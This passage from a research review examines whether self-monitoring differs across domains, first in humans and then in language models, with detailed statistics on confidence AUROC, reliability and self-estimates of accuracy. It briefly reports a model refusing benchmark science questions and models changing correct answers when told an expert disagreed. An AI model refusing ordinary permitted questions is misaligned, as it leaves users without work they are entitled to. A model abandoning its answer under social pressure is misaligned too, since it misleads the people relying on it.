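The patients with prefrontal damage had about half the normal efficiency in perception but nearly normal efficiency in memory, so damage seems able to impair one kind of self-monitoring without impairing the other.

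The last column measures how far apart one person's two scores are:

index = |log(perception M-ratio) − log(memory M-ratio)|

A person whose M-ratio is the same in both tasks scores 0, whether it is 0.5 or 1.0. Someone with 0.5 in one task and 1.0 in the other scores 0.69. The index's name is misleading, because a high score means that the person's metacognition is less consistent across domains. An index of 0.38 means that one M-ratio is about one and a half times the other, and an index of 1.09 means that it is three times the other.

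The index can't be negative, so random error pushes it above zero even when both estimates measure the same ability. Morales and colleagues report an average of 0.95 among healthy people and cite the fact that it is above zero as a sign of domain-specific limits. A fairer baseline than zero would be the index between two random halves of a single task. Comparing groups that took the same test, as Fleming and colleagues did, largely avoids the problem.

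The lesion study was also small, with only seven patients, and their damage extended beyond the area of interest. The dot task might also require more of the same general ability than the word task, in which case moderate damage would show up on the dot task first. Ruling that out would take patients with impaired judgement of memory but intact judgement of perception, and Fleming and colleagues had no patients with that pattern.

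### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict comes from small samples. Morales and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 in 24 people. The 95% interval around that estimate runs from about −0.47 to 0.34, which includes the 0.31 that Lee and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues calculate that a study of 24 people would detect a correlation of that size only 22% of the time.

The second cause is noise in each person's score. Random error weakens a correlation according to a standard formula:

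observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score A × reliability of score B)

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same person on the same task. If the true correlation between two scores is 0.5 and each has a reliability of 0.4, the expected observed correlation is only 0.2. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.5.

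Hierarchical estimation deals with the second problem by modelling the error in each person's score. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, the six correlations averaged 0.15 when the researchers estimated each person separately, and only two were significant. The average rose to 0.48 with the hierarchical model. The researchers also simulated data with known correlations. The hierarchical model's estimates were closer to the true values with 40 questions per task, but the two methods did about equally well with 400.

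There are still reasons to be cautious about the higher figures. The researchers had planned an analysis based on type 2 AUROC but switched to the hierarchical one after collecting the data. Average d' in the dot task was 0.92, low enough to make M-ratios unstable. The difference between the circles also varied randomly from 1 to 25 dots, and people can raise their M-ratio just by noticing which comparisons are easy. The researchers suggest that the shared ability may be skill at judging how hard a question is. That would explain why the link was strongest between dots and general knowledge, where difficulty is fairly obvious, and weakest between dots and arbitrary word pairs.

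The third cause is differences between tasks, which include the choice of domains as well as the yes/no problem. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, found that people's metacognitive performance was strongly correlated across two visual tasks, even though their performance on the tasks themselves was unrelated. Evidence for a general metacognitive ability is therefore clearer within perception than between perception and memory.

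People probably have some general metacognitive ability alongside abilities specific to each domain, but the size of the general part is uncertain. Squaring the correlations in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* shows that two tasks share from less than a tenth to nearly half of the variation between people, depending on the pair.

In the same study, people who gave higher average confidence ratings in one task tended to give higher ratings in the others, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.39. Overall confidence therefore carries over between domains, whether or not the ability to spot errors does.

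### Judging one's ability as a whole

All these experiments measure confidence in single answers, which psychologists call "local" confidence. People also estimate how good they are at a task overall, and psychologists call these estimates "global". The review *The future of metacognition research* (2024) describes a hierarchy in which a student's confidence in one answer affects their estimate for the whole exam, which affects their view of their academic ability. Beliefs about ability may also affect confidence in an answer.

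Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, studied the first step of this hierarchy. Participants did short blocks in which two tasks alternated, each marked by a colour. In both tasks, they judged which box held more dots. Each task could be easy or hard, and could come with or without feedback on each answer. At the end of the block, participants chose the task they thought they had done better at. In the first experiment, their bonus depended on their performance at the task they chose.

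Even without feedback, people could tell the easy task from the hard one, but they underrated themselves. Their accuracy was about 85% on easy tasks and 67% on hard ones, with or without feedback. Yet when an easy task without feedback was paired with a hard task with feedback, they chose the hard one more often, by 28 percentage points. They might have preferred the task with feedback because it was more informative, but they also rated their ability lower on tasks without feedback, which suggests they thought they had done worse.

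In a third experiment, 46 people rated their confidence after each answer on the tasks without feedback. The difference in average confidence between the two tasks predicted which one they chose, and adding accuracy and response time did not improve the prediction. People with higher metacognitive efficiency were also better at picking the easier task when neither gave feedback (a correlation of 0.35). These results fit the idea that people estimate their overall performance on a task from their confidence in single answers, so confidence that tracks accuracy poorly leads to poor estimates. The evidence is correlational, because Rouault and colleagues did not manipulate confidence directly. They also used two versions of the same task, and people may compare their abilities in unrelated fields differently.

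People's overall estimates of their own performance also depend on other factors. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* (2024), a study of about 3,400 people, self-evaluations were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.03), and people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression rated themselves lower.

### The Dunning–Kruger debate

The best-known claim about overall estimates is that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. In one of Kruger and Dunning's 1999 experiments, students in the bottom quarter on a logic test were on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to do well as to recognise a poor performance, so unskilled people carry a "dual burden" of lacking both abilities.

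The same pattern can appear even if everyone has equally good insight. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, will overestimate by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose average is 87.5, will underestimate by 22.5.

Regression to the mean adds to the effect. Some people land in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck. If researchers use the same test to sort people and to measure the error in their self-estimates, that bad luck makes the self-estimates look too high. Researchers can avoid this by sorting people on one set of questions and measuring the error on another.

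In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested 151 people on visual reasoning puzzles. They used 48 puzzles to measure skill and another 90, each followed by a confidence rating, to measure metacognition. Poor performers had lower metacognitive sensitivity, as they would on any task they found hard. But their metacognitive efficiency was no lower than good performers', and they were less confident on average. The Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared in the overall estimates, and differences in performance accounted for nearly all of it.

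In Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning replied that standard corrections for regression to the mean weaken the effect only a little. He also discussed an unnamed study that, like McIntosh and colleagues' work, separated the ability to judge from the ability to perform, and objected that "in real life, there is no separation". This dispute is about which measure matters. Poor performers did have lower sensitivity, but McIntosh and colleagues found no extra defect in self-monitoring after correcting for performance. They also found that differences in metacognition did not produce the overestimation, and Dunning's objection does not refute that result.

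Newer studies still disagree. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026) report that among 383 students taking an English test, low performers were highly confident in both right and wrong answers, which they interpret as support for the dual burden. Without a correction for difficulty, though, this pattern could just reflect the low sensitivity that comes with finding a test hard. According to the University of Bath, Dawson and de Meza's *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* allowed for random error in both test scores and predictions and found that the most able people were the most overconfident, the opposite of Kruger and Dunning's conclusion.

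### What carries over to language models

The two-alternative format is one of several features of the human experiments that are useful for testing models. A model that marks a single statement true or false is answering a yes/no question, the type that weakened the correlations in people. A researcher could instead show the model one true statement and one false one, and ask which is true. There is little evidence that this matters, even for people, but the change is easy to make.

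Difficulty matching is harder to apply to language models. A program can make two boxes of dots harder to tell apart by changing one number, but no single number sets the difficulty of a contract law question, so researchers have to select questions by the model's accuracy. They should then check accuracy again on fresh runs or similar new questions, because some questions will have looked easy or hard by luck. They should also match the spread of difficulty as well as the average, as the words and shapes in the experiment by Morales and colleagues illustrate.

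The Dunning–Kruger debate also applies to claims about domains. If a model estimates its accuracy at 85% in every field, it will overestimate itself most in its weakest field, even if nothing about that field makes it worse at judging itself. And if a researcher uses the same questions to identify the weakest field and to measure overconfidence there, the measured overconfidence will be too high. Using separate sets of questions for the two steps solves this problem, as it does in studies of people.

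Models have some advantages over people as participants. Morales and colleagues mention that a person's confidence in one task can carry over to the next. Running each task in a separate conversation prevents this in a model. Models also don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions where a person answers a hundred, and with that many answers hierarchical estimation is less necessary.

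Morales and colleagues trained a program to tell high confidence from low using patterns of brain activity. In two regions near the brain's midline, a program trained on one of two tasks also worked on the other. In part of the right prefrontal cortex, it worked only within the same task, with 62% accuracy where chance is 50%. These results suggest that people have both general and domain-specific confidence signals. This evidence does not carry over to language models, which have no prefrontal cortex, so experiments on models are needed to find out whether their internal signals are general. Even in people, correlated behaviour is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. The review *Thinking about thinking* (2018) notes that metacognitive abilities can correlate across tasks and still be associated with different brain structures.

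The word "domain" also has a different meaning in this research. Perception and memory are different kinds of mental process, whereas law and chemistry differ mostly in subject matter. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* treated questions on cinema, sport, art, history and geography as a single domain, so its correlations don't show whether metacognition differs between school or professional subjects.

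Finally, a correlation across people assumes a sample of separate individuals from one population. Language models come in families that share training data and methods, and a company may release several versions of nearly the same model. Thirty models may therefore amount to far fewer independent cases, and a correlation between law and chemistry could mostly reflect which company made each model. A hierarchical analysis that treats the models as independent draws from one population would also understate the uncertainty in its results. Even a sound correlation across models would not show whether any one model monitors itself better in law than in chemistry.

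## Comparing domains within models and checking the differences

The largest dataset on differences between domains is Cacioli's atlas of 33 models, collected in March and April 2026. It covers six groups of MMLU subjects, which gives 198 cells, each containing one model's answers in one group, usually 250. The corrected version excludes confidence values that the software had filled in and contains 46,157 answers.

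### The ordering across all 33 models

On average, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on applied and professional questions (including law, medicine and accounting) and worst on formal reasoning and natural science.

| Domain | Mean type 2 AUROC | Best domain for | Worst domain for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 models | 0 models |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
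| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The middle of this table varies a lot between models. Social and moral questions come third on average, but they are the worst domain for nine models, more than any other domain. Cacioli ranked the six domains within each model, and a Friedman test showed that the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). But Kendall's W, which is 0 when the models' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was only 0.17.

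Cells have a median of only 20 errors, so chance can change a score considerably. Cacioli used a bootstrap to estimate by how much. For a cell with 250 answers, a program draws 250 at random from those answers with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates AUROC. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval. The median interval was 0.20 wide.

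An interval 0.20 wide has a margin of error of about 0.10 for one cell, and about 0.14 for the difference between two cells. The average gap between applied questions and formal reasoning was 0.09, so a typical model's gap is smaller than its margin of error. Averaging over 33 models shrinks the margin to about 0.025, so the same data can establish a gap for the whole group without establishing one for any single model.

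Cacioli also resampled all 198 cells together 500 times. Applied questions ranked first every time. Formal reasoning ranked in the bottom two in 93% of the resamples and natural science in 92%. Dropping the 28 cells with fewer than ten errors left the same domains at the top and bottom.

### Correcting for 15 comparisons

Six domains make 15 pairs. If no two domains really differed and the tests were independent, 15 tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive 54% of the time. Holm's method corrects for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 15, the next by 14 and so on, and stops accepting differences once a result exceeds 0.05.

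Before correction, eight of the 15 pairs in the atlas had p-values below 0.05. Factual recall against natural science had a p-value of 0.005, which would look convincing alone, but it was the fifth smallest, so Holm's method multiplies it by 11 and gives 0.057. Only four differences remain significant after correction, those between applied questions and each of formal reasoning, natural science, social and moral questions, and humanities. The difference between applied questions and factual recall is not significant after correction, and formal reasoning and natural science are indistinguishable (p = 0.87).

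These tests treat the 33 models as independent, although Google made twelve of them and Anthropic eight. Resampling questions doesn't fix this, because the models stay the same. A rough check is to average the published scores within each family, then subtract the mean of formal reasoning and natural science from the applied score. The difference is positive in all seven families, but it ranges from about 0.02 for Google's Gemma models and the one model from the Chinese company Zhipu to 0.19 for Gemini, with Anthropic at 0.09 and OpenAI at 0.12. The direction of the difference therefore doesn't depend on one company, though Gemini contributes a lot to its overall size.

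### Why applied questions come first

Differences in difficulty don't explain how the domains rank by AUROC. AUROC tends to rise when a task gets easier, which would put humanities highest and applied questions lowest, since they had the highest and lowest average accuracy of the six groups (92.2% and 82.8%). But that is not the observed ranking, and within models, accuracy and AUROC were unrelated across domains (a correlation of 0.01).

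The mix of questions inside each group could still affect AUROC, and the accuracy check can't rule this out. A model that only adjusted its confidence by subject, lowering it for the harder applied subjects, would gain AUROC from the mix, just as the imaginary models earlier scored higher when law and chemistry were pooled.

Cacioli suggests a different cause. Applied questions often depend on a specific fact, so the model's confidence may show more clearly whether it knows the answer, while a formal problem allows plausible steps towards a wrong answer. The atlas contains no measurements of internal states that could test this explanation. The explanation also fits formal reasoning better than natural science, where many questions depend on specific facts. The prompt may also matter, because it asked for an answer and a number but no working. Models that write out a solution first might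 rate their formal reasoning differently.

### Splitting the questions in half

Split-half reliability shows how much a result depends on the particular questions. A program divides the questions at random into two halves, calculates the scores in each half separately, and correlates the two sets. It then repeats this with new halves. The correlations in the atlas differ enormously, depending on what Cacioli compared:

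| Score compared between halves | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall AUROC | 0.87 |
| Each model's applied score minus its average for formal reasoning and natural science | 0.25 |
| The shape of one model's six-domain profile | 0.16 |

Overall AUROC ranks the models dependably. The average lead of applied questions was also positive in both halves of all 50 splits, so its direction is dependable. But the models with the largest lead in one half often did not have the largest lead in the other. A single model's profile was even less dependable. In a separate run of 100 splits, the typical model's profiles from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.08, and 42% of models had a correlation of zero or below.

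Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the difference. If two halves correlate at r, the reliability of the whole test is

2r ÷ (1 + r)

For the profiles, 0.157 becomes 0.27. The general version of the formula also estimates how long the test would have to be. With k times as many questions, reliability rises from R to

kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R)

Raising reliability from 0.27 to 0.8, a common target for judging individuals, takes about 11 times as many questions, or roughly 2,700 per domain. MMLU has that many suitable questions in only three of the six groups, with just 1,532 in natural science and 987 in humanities. A researcher who wants a dependable profile of one model will need another source of questions, preferably harder ones that yield more errors.

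### Why the same questions make profiles look stable

Some of the atlas's own results seem to contradict the low reliability. Cacioli subtracted each model's average from its six scores, leaving only the shape of its profile, and compared these shapes within and between families. The average correlation was 0.41 within families and 0.09 between them. After Holm's correction, Anthropic's was the only individual family whose models were more alike than chance would explain.

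However, all the models answered questions from the same set of 1,500. Two versions of Claude probably get many of the same ones wrong, so the choice of questions affects their scores in similar ways, as do any real strengths they share. The split-half test removes this shared effect of question choice because its halves have no questions in common.

A rerun of Zhipu's GLM-5 illustrates the same point. In the original run, which stopped after 598 questions, GLM-5 was the only model with a much higher AUROC in humanities than in the applied domain (0.818 against 0.602). Cacioli ran it again three months later. On the same 598 questions, the humanities score was again higher (0.792 against 0.639), and the order of the six domains was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.77. However, the humanities scores rest on only three wrong answers in the original run and two in the rerun, and both runs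 used the same questions. The rerun therefore shows that GLM-5 responds consistently to those questions, but not that it monitors itself well in the humanities.

### Whether the groups are real domains

If natural science were a single domain for confidence, a model that monitors itself well in one science should tend to do so in the others. Cacioli calculated AUROC for individual subjects and correlated the scores across models. The average correlation was 0.17 both for subjects in the same group and for subjects in different groups, so the grouping made no visible difference. Noise must weaken both correlations because each subject has so few errors, but it should weaken them about equally.

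The order of the domains is also less clear at the level of individual subjects. Cacioli ranked the 47 subjects that had at least 30 errors across all models. Applied subjects had an average rank of 19.6, natural science subjects 21.1 and formal subjects 28.8, where a lower number is better. The applied subjects were not significantly ahead of the other two groups combined (p = 0.18), and natural science subjects no longer look weak. A lawyer therefore can't assume that the applied score of 0.750 holds for law, or a chemist that the natural science score of 0.662 holds for chemistry.

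### When one model has a large gap

The widest gap in the atlas is Gemini 2.5 Pro's, between 0.889 on applied questions (interval 0.794 to 0.960) and 0.485 on natural science (0.470 to 0.497). The intervals are far apart, and Cacioli concludes that the difference is not sampling noise. A reader might well decide that this model can't tell when it is wrong about science.

The science interval is suspicious. It is only 0.03 wide, one of the narrowest in the atlas, yet it rests on seven wrong answers out of 171. The figures are consistent with all seven wrong answers sharing the top rating with 159 of the 164 right ones, and the other five right answers having lower ratings. Counting ties as half, AUROC is then 159 × 0.5 ÷ 164, or 0.485. In that case, resampling the seven errors always produces seven errors with the top rating, so the interval doesn't reflect uncertainty about how the model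 would rate other wrong answers.

Suppose Gemini really gives half its science errors a lower rating than nearly all its right answers. Its true AUROC would then be about 0.73, close to its overall score. There would still be a 1 in 128 chance of seven errors in a row getting the top rating, and the atlas has 28 cells with fewer than ten errors where this could happen by chance. The gap is a good reason to test Gemini 2.5 Pro on several hundred hard science questions, but not yet to distrust its confidence in science more than another model's.

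The narrow interval also distorts one of the robustness checks. When Cacioli weighted each cell by its precision, the mean for natural science fell to 0.534. If the weights follow the published intervals, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets nearly half the weight in that average. The check that drops cells with few errors is more trustworthy, and it gives a mean of 0.672 for natural science.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is a better candidate for a real difference. Its AUROC is 0.818 on applied questions, with 29 errors, and 0.539 on formal reasoning, with 41 errors. Judging from the intervals, the gap of 0.28 is about 4.6 standard errors. A strict correction for all 495 possible comparisons in the atlas (15 domain pairs in each of 33 models) requires a gap of about 3.9 standard errors. Some single-model differences may therefore be real even though reliability is low on average. This result applies only to this prompt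 and to MMLU's formal questions, and a proper test would use new questions.

### Trivia questions by domain

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli compared domains differently. The table shows the four small models' meta-I2r by domain on 5,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA, with token probabilities as the confidence signal.

| Domain | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
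|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.275 | 0.331 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| Arts and literature | 0.191 | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.213 |
| Sports | 0.127 | 0.269 | 0.350 | 0.213 |
| History and politics | 0.143 | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.192 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.284 | 0.241 | 0.184 |
| Science and technology | 0.079 | 0.256 | 0.140 | 0.148 |

Science and technology is lowest for all four models. If their rankings were random and independent, the chance of all four having the same lowest domain would be 1 in 216. The rankings aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions and two are versions of Llama 3, so the agreement is less surprising than that probability suggests.

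The individual gaps are mostly small. On all 5,000 questions, the 95% intervals extend about 0.02 on either side of each model's score. Only 634 questions concern science and technology, so the margin there should be nearly three times as wide. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's gap of 0.10 between science and its next-lowest domain is probably real, but Gemma-2's gap of 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

These figures come from the corrected scoring. Cacioli has withdrawn an earlier claim that arts and literature was the strongest domain for every model. Pop culture is strongest for three models, and sports is strongest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

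Science ranks near the bottom in both the atlas and the trivia study. Because the two used different models, questions and confidence signals, their agreement is some reason to take the pattern seriously. But meta-I2r corrects only partly for difficulty, so hard science questions could lower it even if a model uses its evidence equally well in every domain. The trivia study also had no counterpart to the atlas's applied questions, so it cannot check the atlas's firmest result, that applied questions rank highest.

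In their survey, Liu and colleagues cite Cacioli's work as early evidence that metacognitive efficiency depends on the domain. They also repeat his finding that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in opposite orders. Cacioli has since withdrawn those M-ratios, though the differences between domains remain when measured with meta-I2r.

### Better monitoring or fewer confident errors

A new version of a model can score a higher AUROC because it has started to doubt its mistakes, or because it no longer makes the mistakes it used to be sure of. Cacioli separates these with a paired-item method, which follows the same questions from one version to the next:

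1. Take the questions that both versions answered.
2. Keep those that the earlier version got wrong with a confidence of at least 70.
3. Count how many the later version gets right.
4. For those it still gets wrong, calculate the average change in confidence.
5. Check the later version's confidence on questions that it gets wrong and the earlier version got right.

| Earlier and later version | AUROC | Confident errors | Now right | Confidence change where still wrong |
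|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7 | 0.708 to 0.792 | 80 | 45.0% | −6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V3.2 | 0.716 to 0.734 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 to R1 | 0.734 to 0.769 | 135 | 47.4% | −1.8 |

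Gemma 4 corrected most of Gemma 3's confident errors, but its average confidence was 90.8 on the 32 questions it newly got wrong. Users will see far fewer mistakes, but the model's confidence gives little warning of those that remain. Claude Opus 4.5 made almost as many errors as Opus 4.1 (79 against 86), but its average confidence on the errors that persisted fell from 89.1 to 81.2.

Choosing questions on which the earlier version was confident could produce such a fall by regression to the mean. This effect seems small, because confidence didn't fall from Opus 4.5 to 4.7, even though Cacioli chose the questions by the same rule.

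A more serious doubt is that Opus 4.5's confidence fell just as much on the old errors it had corrected (from 85.7 to 77.9). It seems to have become better at recognising tricky questions, but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones within that set. Recognising tricky questions still helps users decide which answers to check.

Cacioli's label for the Gemma step, "error removal", also describes only part of the gain in AUROC. AUROC compares the ratings of right and wrong answers and doesn't depend on how many errors there are, so removing errors at random would leave it unchanged. It rises only if the errors that disappear had higher ratings than those that stay, or if the ratings change. Gemma 4's average confidence on the questions it corrected rose from 94.8 to 97.2, a little above its confidence on its new errors, so some of the gain comes from ratings near the top of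 the scale moving slightly apart.

The method would suit comparing domains, since a new model might improve in law by answering more questions correctly and in chemistry by being less confident. The atlas is too small for that comparison, because Opus 4.1's 80 confident errors average only about 13 per domain.

### Compressed models

People often run open models in quantised form, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Quantisation could in principle change a model's domain profile without changing its overall accuracy much. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that it changed average confidence only slightly in most cases, but caused larger drops for particular pairs of model and dataset, including a 10% drop for Mistral-7B at 4 bits. These results bear only on bias, however, because they measure average confidence.

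The earlier comparison of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at two levels of precision is more direct. Compression didn't change the order of the four domains by AUROC, which is encouraging, though the result comes from one model on 3,000 questions. Their order by M-ratio did change (geography's M-ratio rose from 0.80 to 1.21), but that shouldn't count as evidence because the questions were open-ended.

That result matters for the trivia study because all four of its models ran in compressed form. Cacioli argues that compression does little harm because the measures use only the order of the confidence values. The stable AUROC ranking supports his argument, but it comes from only one model.

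### Models released since the atlas

The atlas stops at models from spring 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Newer results by domain exist, but they measure other things. The best known come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, an automated agent wrote 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. The main score is

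index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, which also include partly right answers and refusals to answer.

At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads overall with an index of 67 and answered 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% wrongly, so when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time rather than declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

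The index combines knowledge and restraint in one score, so a model that gets 60% right and 20% wrong in law, and 40% right and none wrong in chemistry, scores 40 in both. The hallucination rate measures self-monitoring more closely, but a model can lower it by declining nearly everything, including questions it would have got right. In its published chart of domain scores, Artificial Analysis scales each domain separately, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The chart therefore helps a lawyer choose a model, but it doesn't show whether that model is more reliable in law than in science.

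Safety filters complicate comparisons for the newest Claude models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing company Vals AI, which sent questions to Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 refused them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 93.2% with this fallback and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. A domain profile made with the fallback would combine two models' answers in science, while answers in other domains would come mostly from Fable 5. Artificial Analysis also lists its Fable 5.2 results as including a fallback.

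Some recent work suggests that confidence quality doesn't differ much between domains. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models on three sets of questions, each more specialised than the last. Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, but a rank-based measure of confidence quality stayed about the same. This fits the atlas's finding that harder domains don't automatically have worse confidence. It is weaker evidence that domains don't differ, because the comparison used whichever confidence method worked best for each model on each set, which can hide domains where the usual method fails.

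*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests 15 models and reports bias separately for different types of question. The test has 200 questions, so there are few of each type. The results concern overconfidence more than the ability to spot errors.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) measured how often models changed their answers in medicine, science and law after being told that an expert disagreed. The models tested were as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. Four of them, pooled, changed their answers in 5.4% of medical cases, 8.3% of science cases and 9.4% of legal cases. In another pool of five models, the rate was highest in medicine (22.7%) and lowest in science (8.8%). The order of the domains depends on the models, and yielding to an expert is a different behaviour from noticing one's own mistake.

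Better models are also harder to measure because they make fewer errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, five OpenAI models judged the same 108 medical cases. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC, 0.919, but it made only six errors. GPT-5 nano scored 0.644 with 31 errors. The researchers could not estimate an AUROC for GPT-5.5, the newest of the five, and they call for harder, borderline cases where the diagnosis is ambiguous.

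## Testing what models say about their own strengths

Reliably measuring a model's accuracy in each domain takes thousands of graded questions, but a single prompt is enough to ask the model for its own estimates. To test those estimates, a researcher grades the model on questions from each domain and compares its measured accuracy with what it claimed. The result depends heavily on how the researcher scores the comparison and how many questions they use.

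### Scoring a set of claims

Suppose a model's true accuracies are 0.95 in law, 0.85 in history, 0.70 in biology and 0.50 in chemistry. Four scores describe how well its claims fit:

- Mean absolute error is the average distance between claim and accuracy, ignoring the sign.
- Signed bias is the average claim minus the average accuracy.
- Shape error is the mean absolute error that remains after subtracting the average claim from every claim and the average accuracy from every accuracy.
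- Correlation measures whether higher claims go with higher accuracies across the domains.

In symbols, with D domains,

shape error = (1/D) × Σ |(claim − average claim) − (accuracy − average accuracy)|

Here are three sets of claims that the model might make:

| | Law | History | Biology | Chemistry | Absolute error | Bias | Shape error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 | | | | |
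| Flat claims | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.175 | +0.15 | 0.15 | undefined |
| Low claims | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Exaggerated claims | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |

The flat claims miss by 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40, an average of 0.175. The low claims miss by 0.25 every time, so their average error is larger, but they get the order of the four fields and the gaps between them exactly right. This makes them far more useful, because someone who graded enough answers in one field to discover the 0.25 error could correct the claims in all four by adding 0.25. Adding a constant to the flat claims would not help a user work out which field to double-check.

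Flat claims at any level have the same shape error, which is the average distance of the true accuracies from their own mean, here 0.15. This is a good benchmark because claims with a larger shape error describe the differences between domains less accurately than claims that ignore those differences. However, shape error alone can miss a correct ranking. The exaggerated claims rank the domains perfectly but make the gaps twice as wide as they are, so they score no better than the flat claims. Correlation reflects the correct ranking but not the level or spacing of the claims, so a researcher needs to report it alongside bias and shape error.

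### Claims about 20 subjects

*LADDER*, from October 2026, is the largest test of such claims by academic subject. Yin and colleagues gave 18 models the names of 20 MMLU subjects and asked them to estimate their accuracy in each subject, from 0 to 1, before answering any questions. They then compared these estimates with each model's results in 50 sessions of 50 questions.

For 14 of the 18 models, the claims had a lower absolute error than a constant guess of 0.5. That is an easy standard for a strong model, since 0.5 is 43 points too low for one that gets 93% right. A flat claim provides a harder test of whether the model can tell its strong subjects from its weak ones. These are the results for six of the models, with all sessions pooled:

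| Model | Accuracy | Bias of its claims | Shape error of its claims | Shape error of a flat claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | −0.03 | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −0.06 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −0.68 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −0.22 | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.01 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +0.25 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

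For 13 of the 18 models, a flat claim, the same for every subject, matched or beat the model's own claims on shape error. For the other five, the model's claims were better by at most 0.009. GPT-5.4 shows the usual pattern. Its claims were almost exactly right on average, but they captured the differences between subjects less accurately than a flat claim did.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 had similar shape errors but very different biases. DeepSeek probably wrote 0.25 for every subject. Its claims must have averaged about 0.25, the accuracy of blind guessing among four options, and their shape error is the same as it would be if every claim were identical. The similar shape errors are therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek knows its relative strengths as well as GPT-5.5 does. The prompt began by telling the model to answer "without any interaction history or task outcomes", and DeepSeek may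 have responded with the rate for someone who knows nothing. When Yin and colleagues asked it about ten categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, its claims averaged 0.86, the same as its accuracy. The bias of −0.68 probably reflects one reply to one prompt more than how the model generally rates itself, so a researcher should ask for the claims several times in different words.

A model's estimate of its accuracy in a subject can also disagree with its confidence in individual answers. The three Claude models underestimated their accuracy by 16 to 22 points when asked about subjects, but their expected calibration error on individual questions from those subjects was only 2 to 5 points. Averaging Claude Opus 4.7's confidence over a set of law questions would probably give a better estimate of its accuracy in law than asking how accurate it is in law, though Yin and colleagues did not run that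 comparison by subject.

A subject's name also doesn't specify how difficult the questions are. GPT-5.4's claimed accuracies for the ten MMLU-Pro categories were all between 0.80 and 0.88, while its actual accuracies ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. Its bias was +0.24, compared with +0.01 on the ordinary exam. The model was given only the category names, and "physics" covers both school exercises and research problems. A fair test has to specify the level of the questions, and users should do the same when they ask a model about its strengths.

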